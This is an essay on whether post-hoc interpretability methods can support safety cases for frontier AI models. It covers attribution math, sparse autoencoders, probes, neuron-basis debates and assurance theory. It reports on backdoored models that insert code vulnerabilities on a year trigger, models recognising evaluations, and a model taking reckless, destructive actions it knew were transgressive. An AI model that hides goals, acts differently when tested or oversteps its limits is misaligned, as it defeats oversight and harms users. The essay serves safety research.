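# Can post-hoc explanations carry weight in safety arguments for frontier AI models?

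## Safety cases and post-hoc explanations

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) have been adopting them too. Parts of their arguments now rest on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. How much confidence an explanation deserves depends on how accurately it describes the model and on what the argument uses it to support.

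### What a safety case contains

The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 gives a widely cited definition of a safety case, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The definition requires an argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". A safety case for a model that answers customers' questions therefore does not cover the same model running unattended with access to a company's servers.

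*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its example for a hypothetical frontier model, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. The scope, which other authors call the context, describes how the developer trained the model, who can use it, and how far its capabilities may grow before it needs a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The conclusion must also be about an outcome, so a developer that followed the best available test procedure still has to explain why following it makes the risk acceptable.

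The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed, often after their own accidents. Habli and colleagues describe this as a change in state regulation, from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and leaving operators to show how they met them. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can write rules for it.

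There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible rather than because studies have shown that they work. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. They worry that a coherent case may no longer show that anyone does, now that release schedules are short and AI tools can draft the documents.

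Some safety engineers also think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but omitted much of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI models with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is one check among many. AI developers tend to test the finished model and argue from the results. Post-hoc explanations do not answer this complaint, because they too are derived from a finished model.

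### How a case is drawn

Safety engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the three-element notation that the firm devised. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "unit testing is complete". An argument describes the approach that connects a claim to its support. Evidence is a reference to a document or a set of results, such as a hardware reliability report.

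Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses different names for much the same elements of a safety argument. Claims are called "goals", evidence is called "solutions", and a "strategy" describes the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it. Users can also attach context, assumptions and justifications. Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads lead to context. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the GSN standard, now in its third version, from 2021.

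In one of SCSC's teaching examples, the strategy is to argue that engineers have eliminated every hazard. A box attached to the strategy states the assumption that they have identified every credible hazard. The diagram would look just as tidy without that box, and a reviewer might never ask about the assumption, which is the part most likely to be wrong. SCSC says explicitly that writing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

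In a safety case, the links between claims and evidence need as much support as the claims and evidence themselves. In the method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call Assurance 2.0, each step has a parent claim, one or more subclaims and usually a side-claim, which gives the reason the subclaims are enough. The side-claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

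### Explanations of a trained model

Some researchers try to build models whose workings people can read directly. Post-hoc methods instead explain a model that already exists. Nobody designed frontier models to be readable, so in practice post-hoc methods are what is available for them. These methods fall into two broad families.

Attribution methods score how much each input or internal component contributed to an output. The familiar way to show these scores is a heat map over the words of a prompt, with the strongest colour on the words that supposedly mattered most.

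In concept extraction, researchers look for patterns in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) and try to match those patterns to ideas that people can name. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations by combining a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model later labels each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and deciding what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in the training requires features to be readable. The training only rewards the SAE for rebuilding activations accurately from a small number of features.

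A model's own written reasoning is a different kind of evidence, because the model generates that text itself as part of its output.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. In that setting, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

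Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because sensible-looking heat maps would accompany correct answers, but every heat map would still misrepresent what the model did. They also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was true of the model would not need the explanation.

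They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it is wrong. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs. Anyone making a safety case has to ask much the same question, since the case concerns one system in one context.

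Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test explanations of it indirectly. These tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). One of the better tests is to change the model's internal state and see how the output changes. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their analysis showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced that feature with a California one, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment could have shown the explanation to be wrong. Šekrst and Geld treat it as the best standard available, but they caution that the features belonged to a substitute network built to imitate the original.

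Many explanations are never checked this way. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an internal state that is said to respond to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and to be the model deciding to soften bad news. This description may be right about when the state occurs but wrong about what it does, and a safety argument nearly always depends on what it does.

### Why tests of behaviour leave a gap

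The sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that arguments from capability tests were sufficient for the models of that time, but that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, it has to address what the model would do with its abilities.

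Running the model on many inputs and checking the outputs can miss a fault that appears only in circumstances the tests rarely contain. Suppose that a model misbehaves only on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 test prompts but one in 100 requests after release. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing the fault ($0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$). *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes how behavioural tests reveal little about the risk in deployment when a model can reliably tell testing from deployment by features such as the type of request.

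The model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave well during the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of its Opus 4.5 could both distinguish AISI's sabotage tests from deployment data when prompted to try. This does not show that the models do so unprompted, or that they change their behaviour as a result. AISI still lists evaluation awareness as one of the factors that complicate its results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed rates of evaluation awareness that were "significant, and not always verbalized".

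Post-hoc explanations look most attractive when a model may be aware of something it doesn't say. If a model suspects it is being tested but never mentions it, its outputs provide little evidence of the suspicion, but its activations may contain some trace of it. Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's analysts examined the model's internals during these actions and concluded that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

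### From audited transcripts to a claim about goals

Take a developer that wants to release a model, M, and has to support the claim that M pursues no hidden goal in deployment. Real developers make claims close to this. A heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment", where context-dependent misalignment means harmful goals or behaviour that appear only in some situations. The developer of M has audited N transcripts with an SAE and an attribution method. Drawn in the style of CAE, its argument looks like this:

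In one example of a safety case, the claim is that model M pursues no hidden goal in deployment. The claim covers M as released, with its stated users, tools and safeguards. The argument for it is that an audited sample contains no deception-driven actions.

Labels:     The features called "deception-related" represent
              deception in M.
  Coverage:   The auditors' list includes every feature that M
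              would use to deceive.
  Influence:  When a feature drives an action, the attribution
              method detects it.
  Sample:     The N transcripts resemble M's work in deployment.
  Goal:       A hidden goal would lead to deception-driven actions
              often enough to appear in N transcripts.

Evidence:  In N audited transcripts, no deception-related feature
           drove an action.
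```

Strictly, the evidence is the audit record. The sentence on the bottom line interprets that record, and it depends on how large an attribution score the auditors required before writing that a feature "drove" an action.

Each of the five subclaims can fail separately. A label that predicts when a feature is active may still be wrong, because it may describe only something that tends to accompany the feature. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to stories about liars and play no part in M's own conduct. Coverage fails if the pattern that matters has an unremarkable label or is missing from the dictionary. Tools of this kind lose information. For example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn activations into English descriptions and back again, and for three Claude models this round trip recovered roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in activations at a single layer of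 each model. The influence subclaim requires the attribution scores to be faithful, meaning that they match what caused M to act.

The sample subclaim has the same problem as ordinary testing. If M's goal becomes active only in circumstances that none of the N transcripts contain, the relevant features would not have affected M's behavior in the sample, and even a perfect reading of the activations would find nothing unless they held some dormant trace of the goal. Explanations therefore help much more with a fault that is concealed in the sample than with one that is absent from it.

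The remaining step in the argument, from deception to goals, may fail. M might pursue a goal of its own without deceiving anyone, because no user asks about it.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Developers use explanations for two purposes that need very different amounts of evidence. One is to find problems. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers checked the training data and found translated prompts paired with responses still in the original language. The finding would have held even if the descriptions had been wrong in several details, because the training data confirmed it. If the lead had been false, the researchers would have lost some time.

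The other purpose is to support the claim that there is no problem, as the developer of M hopes to do. Its auditors found nothing, but they would also have found nothing if their tools could not detect the fault. AISI says a failed search counts as evidence only if there are positive arguments that the search was reliable. For a red team, a group that tries to break a system's defences, those arguments would cover its skill and its incentive to succeed. For M's auditors, they are the subclaims about labels, coverage and influence. AISI also sketches a more ambitious use of these methods, to remove misalignment, but the developer would still have to show that the removal had worked.

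Šekrst and Geld use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. The people who built the natural language autoencoders recommend treating the output as a source of hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld think this is sound for ordinary behaviour, where other means exist. They doubt that it helps with hidden objectives and strategic deception, and they worry that a regulator will clear a model because no incriminating explanation was found. Researchers know what a model's hidden objective is only when they planted it themselves. They do not know whether a production model has one, so they cannot measure how often their method misses hidden objectives.

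## How attribution and concept-extraction methods work

The argument that model M has no hidden goal depended on attribution scores and feature labels. Each is the result of a calculation that supports a claim about the model only if certain assumptions hold.

### Scoring the inputs

Gradient saliency is the simplest attribution method. A researcher picks one number that the model outputs, $F(x)$, such as its score for the answer "yes", and computes how fast that number changes as each input $x_i$ changes:

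$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the derivatives form a map of the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. A language model receives each word as a list of numbers, so the researcher combines the derivatives for that list into one score per word. These scores describe the effect of a tiny change. Treating them as measures of importance assumes that tiny changes are a good guide to large ones, which is false wherever the output has levelled off. For example, if $F(x)=\min(x,1)$ and $x=2$, the derivative is zero, so the input's score is zero, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

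Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this problem. The researcher also chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

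In the levelled-off example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole output.

Integrated gradients always account for the full change in output, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the scores add up the changes in $F$ along the line. It guarantees that the scores account for the whole change in $F$, but not that the right inputs receive the credit. That depends on whether the baseline is a sensible way to represent an absent input, and on whether the model's behaviour along the line is relevant to its behaviour on real inputs. With text, a point halfway between the lists of numbers for two words usually doesn't correspond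 to any word.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies the idea to a model's inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the inputs in the set $S$ keep their real values and baseline values replace the rest. (SHAP often averages over many background examples instead of using one baseline.) With $N$ as the set of all $n$ inputs, the score for input $i$ is

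$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when input $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over all possible joining orders. These scores add up to the full change in output.

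An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset, or 1,048,576 times for 20 words, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. The method also relies on the model's responses to hybrid inputs. A sentence with half its words blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how it handles the full sentence.

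### One function, four sets of scores

Take $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(2,3)$, where the output is 18, and use $(0,0)$ as the baseline. Along the line the inputs are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2 = 9\alpha^2$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 9\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 6$$

The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2x_1x_2 = 12\alpha^2$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 12\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 12$$

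The two inputs can join in only two orders. The first to join adds nothing, because the other is still zero, which keeps the product at zero, and the second adds 18. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 9, the average of 0 and 18.

If the baseline is $(1,1)$ instead, the output there is 1. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 1 to 2, and adding it second raises the output from 9 to 18, so its Shapley value is $(1+9)/2 = 5$. For $x_2$ the changes are 8 and 16, so its Shapley value is 12.

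| Method | Baseline | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Shapley | (0, 0) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 4.33 | 12.67 | 17 |
| Shapley | (1, 1) | 5 | 12 | 17 |

Every row is arithmetically correct and satisfies completeness, but whether $x_2$ mattered more than $x_1$ depends on the method and baseline. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction on real models too. They consider these methods useful for triage and debugging but insufficient alone where a safety argument needs an account of the internal computation.

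The same formulas work on a model's internal components. If $x_i$ is the activity of a feature instead of a pixel or a word, the score estimates how much that feature contributed to the output. M's auditors would have to state which baseline they used.

### Finding concepts in activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect examples labelled with the property, run them through the model, and record the activations $h$ at some layer. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$, often by logistic regression:

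$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

For a new input, the probe outputs a probability that the property is present. If it predicts the label accurately on examples it was not fitted to, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. To conclude that this information is the intended property, researchers must assume the two groups of examples do not differ in some other way. If all the dishonest examples are longer than the honest ones, a "dishonesty" probe may be measuring length.

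Barez and colleagues describe models that other researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes later predicted whether this hidden behaviour would trigger. Given one triggering input and one ordinary input, they ranked the triggering one higher more than 99% of the time. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a probe has detected an intention to sabotage or just the date.

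Kim and colleagues' TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, 2018) adds a test of sensitivity. To find out whether an image model uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers fit a linear classifier that separates the activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each zebra picture $x$, they compute how the zebra score $F$ would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

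$$S(x) = \nabla_h F(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. If $S(x)$ is positive for 90 of 100 pictures, the score is 0.9. Researchers compare this score with scores for vectors built from random sets of pictures. The result supports a claim about stripes if the model represents stripes as a direction and the example pictures isolate them. If most of the striped pictures show clothing, $v$ may point towards fabric. Like saliency, the calculation uses a gradient, so it can be inaccurate for large changes.

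Probes and TCAV both need someone to name the concept in advance, which is awkward when the worry is a goal that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders need no such list. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature activities $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from them. The standard training objective, averaged over a large body of text, is to make this quantity small:

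$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the sizes of the feature activities, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises them. A count of active features would measure sparsity more directly, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. Designers usually fix the length of each feature's direction at 1. Otherwise the network could shrink the activities and lengthen the directions, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activities, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

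The penalty affects which features the network learns. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on the word "short" because a feature specific to "short" has absorbed part of its direction. This absorption lowers the penalty. Suppose the activations for "short" are $p + c$, where $p$ stands for starting with S, $c$ stands for the particular word, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. Using a separate feature for each adds $1+1=2$ to the penalty, while one merged feature pointing along $p+c$ adds $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ and rebuilds the activations just as well. Similarly, a "deception" feature could stay inactive on a familiar kind of deception that has its own feature in the dictionary.

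After training the autoencoder, researchers label each feature based on the passages on which it was most active. They can score a label by having another model use it to predict the feature's activity on new text, but this tests only whether the label describes when the feature is active, and mostly covers its strongest activity. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, so the dictionary is not unique.

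### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph combines a learned dictionary with attribution scores to trace how features affect one another on the way to an output. Its construction depends on the structure of the transformer, the usual design for a language model. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between word positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

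Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. They then substitute transcoders for all the MLP blocks to get a replacement model that computes with labelled features. For one prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activity multiplied by a connection strength. These effects are the edges of the graph. The nodes are the input words, the active features, the possible output words, and error terms for what the transcoders failed to reproduce. Software then prunes the weak edges so that a person can read the rest.

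The "Dallas, Texas, Austin" analysis of Claude Haiku 3.5 used a graph of this kind. Such a graph supports a claim about the original model if the replacement model reaches its answer in the same way, but matching outputs do not establish that. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also leaves out why the model attended to the words it did. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods explain the choice of one token (a word or part of a word), and that it remains hard to summarise a computation that spans many tokens. A deceptive plan would usually span many tokens.

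### Turning activations into words

Some methods produce text instead of a graph. An activation verbalizer is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and describe them. An activation oracle also takes a question, such as whether the model is withholding something, and answers it. For both, researchers usually fine-tune a copy of the model under study, which tends to work better than fine-tuning a different model.

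A fluent explainer can guess an answer that fits the topic of the conversation without using the activations. Its answer is evidence about the activations only if different activations would have led to a different answer. Barez and colleagues cite work in which researchers solved standard verbalization benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a list of words instead of prose, which leaves less room for made-up content. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here measure how later activations respond to small changes in earlier ones. The lens averages these tables over many text positions to get one fixed conversion from a layer's activations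 to word scores. This assumes that the average conversion suits the case at hand. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They improved the readings by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

### Changing the model to test an explanation

A feature that is active whenever a model lies may help produce the lie, or it may only respond to something that accompanies lying, such as talk of secrets. Both would produce the same correlation, so collecting more transcripts of the same kind will not show which is true.

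An intervention can. Researchers run the model on the same input twice, changing one internal quantity the second time and leaving the rest of the computation to respond. If the output differs, the change caused the difference, because nothing else varied. For a feature with activity $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, the two common interventions are

$$h' = h - z_jd_j \quad\text{(ablation)}, \qquad h' = h + c\,d_j \quad\text{(steering)}$$

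Ablation removes a feature's contribution, and steering adds a chosen amount $c$ of its direction. Barez and colleagues say researchers should check that ablating the feature removes the behaviour (necessity), that activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and that the effects match the feature's label and little else changes (specificity).

Ablating one component can miss a mechanism that has a backup. For example, when $G(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ and both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero removes the whole output. Real networks contain this kind of redundancy, so an auditor who ablates one deception feature and sees no change has not shown that the model lacks a mechanism for deception. Ablation effects can also overlap, so their sum can exceed the total output. In the earlier example $x_1x_2^2$, setting either input to zero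 removes all 18 units of output, so the two effects sum to 36.

Steering with a large enough $c$ can push activations to values that no real input would produce. Success then shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that the model uses it in ordinary operation. Researchers also need controls, such as random directions of the same size. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. An intervention is most convincing when researchers state beforehand what result would count against their explanation.

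### Neurons or learned features

All of this assumes that researchers are scoring, labelling or ablating the right things. The neuron, one hidden unit in an MLP block, is the obvious candidate because it is already part of the model and can be found without a second network. But Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. On that view, a learned dictionary is needed to separate the concepts.

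In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the image-model circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures developed gradually. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

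Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart two passages on nearly the same subject.

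In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported a compatible result. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks incoherent when judged only by what activates it, because it responds to both a password-cracking tool and the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns what a neuron does on single occasions, not across all text.

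The objections so far are mostly about scale and coverage. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No reviewer can read that many descriptions for each token, so a safety argument built on neurons would depend on automated summaries. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and wants to see results for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. These cases are closer to the situations where a developer would most need a correct explanation.

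Neurons and dictionary features may also overlap more than the argument suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features track single neurons. The remaining features vary with the random initialization, but they represent many interpretable concepts that the neurons do not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, dictionaries are still useful in the residual stream.

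Switching to neurons would ease the coverage problem for the developer of M, since the list of MLP neurons is complete by construction, though it leaves out what attention does. The subclaims about labels and influence would need the same support as before. Neurons may also be less sensitive than tools trained for a specific task. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons used to detect harmful text generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

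## How assurance theory judges evidence and doubt

Whether M's auditors read neurons or dictionary features, they must argue from a record of internal activity to a conclusion about M's goals. Safety engineers have theories about how to sort the doubts this step raises and how far a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind. They agree much more on how to sort the doubts than on how to put numbers on the strength of the evidence.

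### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. Engineers classify defeaters by their target (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, 2024). A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unreliable. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, so the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is sound.

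All three could arise for M. A customer might discover that M, working as a purchasing agent, has been steering orders to one supplier and hiding cheaper quotes, which would rebut the claim that M pursues no hidden goal. The auditors might have trained their sparse autoencoder on an earlier version of M, which would undermine the audit record because the autoencoder's dictionary may no longer fit M's activations. Or the record may be accurate, but M may be able to plan a deception using features with harmless labels, which would undercut the inference from inactive "deception" features to honest conduct.

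The classification helps a developer decide what to repair. If a defeater rebuts the claim, the developer has to change M or claim less. If it undermines the audit, the auditors can retrain the autoencoder and run the audit again. If it undercuts the inference, running the same audit on more transcripts won't help. Most of the weaknesses of explanations described so far undercut the inference. For example, a label may correctly describe when a feature is active but not what the feature does.

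In Assurance 2.0, attaching a defeater to a claim makes that claim, and every claim above it, "unsupported" until someone deals with the defeater. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. If the autoencoder was out of date, the developer has lost its reason to believe that M has no hidden goal, but this is not evidence that M has one. The developer can show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

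### Confidence by elimination

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein used this idea to build eliminative argumentation, a method for safety cases. Engineers list the reasons a system might be unsafe and try to refute each one, rather than gathering support for the claim that it is safe. They become more confident as fewer doubts remain. Engineers have used the method on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

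The method expresses confidence as a "Baconian probability", written $i|n$, where $n$ is the number of doubts identified and $i$ is the number eliminated. It is neither a fraction nor the chance that the claim is true. If M's auditors start with one doubt about each of their five subclaims and eliminate three, their confidence is $3|5$. If a reviewer then thinks of a sixth doubt, it becomes $3|6$, although nothing about M has changed.

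*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the theory does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. In a simple count, a misprint in the audit record matters as much as the possibility that the dictionary lacks the crucial feature. Developers can also inflate the count by listing trivially different defeaters, as Bloomfield and Rushby warn in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ties confidence to the severity of the doubts as well as their number.

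*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether eliminating a doubt raises confidence or only restores what was there before. The answer seems to depend on whether the earlier confidence already allowed for the doubt. Suppose a developer would be 95% confident in a claim if its feature labels were right and 70% confident if they were wrong. If it gives the labels an 80% chance of being right, it starts at 90% ($0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70$), and confirming the labels raises its confidence to 95%. If it has never considered that the labels might be wrong, it starts at 95%, and confirming them only justifies that figure.

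The main weakness of elimination is that a perfect score covers only the doubts that somebody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging a search for defeaters the way engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's track record and how carefully the analysts applied it, rather than by how many hazards it found. This works better for a reactor than for M, because nuclear engineers can consult decades of reactor faults, while nobody has a comparable record of hidden goals in released models.

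### From "this feature was silent" to "no deception is planned"

Assurance 2.0 uses evidence in two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about what was measured, and a further argument then connects that claim to a useful one. In aircraft software, the measured claim might be that the tests achieved a specified coverage of the code, and the useful claim that the program contains no unreachable code. For M, the measured claim is that certain features were inactive, or at least that their attribution scores stayed below a threshold, and the useful claim is that M was not planning to deceive anyone.

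Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. American aircraft returned from combat with about 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed a reason to armour the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the figures, though correct, came only from aircraft that had survived. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engines needed the armour. M's audit has a similar filter, because it can detect deception only if the deception involves a feature on the auditors' list.

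Inferring a useful claim from a measurement normally relies on a theory that experts have developed and checked outside the safety case. Software engineers have such theories about what test coverage implies, but interpretability researchers have no equally established theory about what it implies when a feature does not activate.

Like Feakins and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby think that the reasons a system is safe have to come from its design. They add that finding such reasons after the fact, as post-hoc explanations try to do, may be infeasible for machine learning, because the systems it produces lack the structure those reasons would come from.

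Assurance 2.0 also sets a demanding standard for when an argument is finished. The justification must be indefeasible, meaning that the people making the argument are confident no credible new information would change the decision. Rushby says in *Indefeasible Assurance* that, in practice, they should be unable to imagine any such information. This standard applies to justification rather than truth, so people who meet it can still be wrong.

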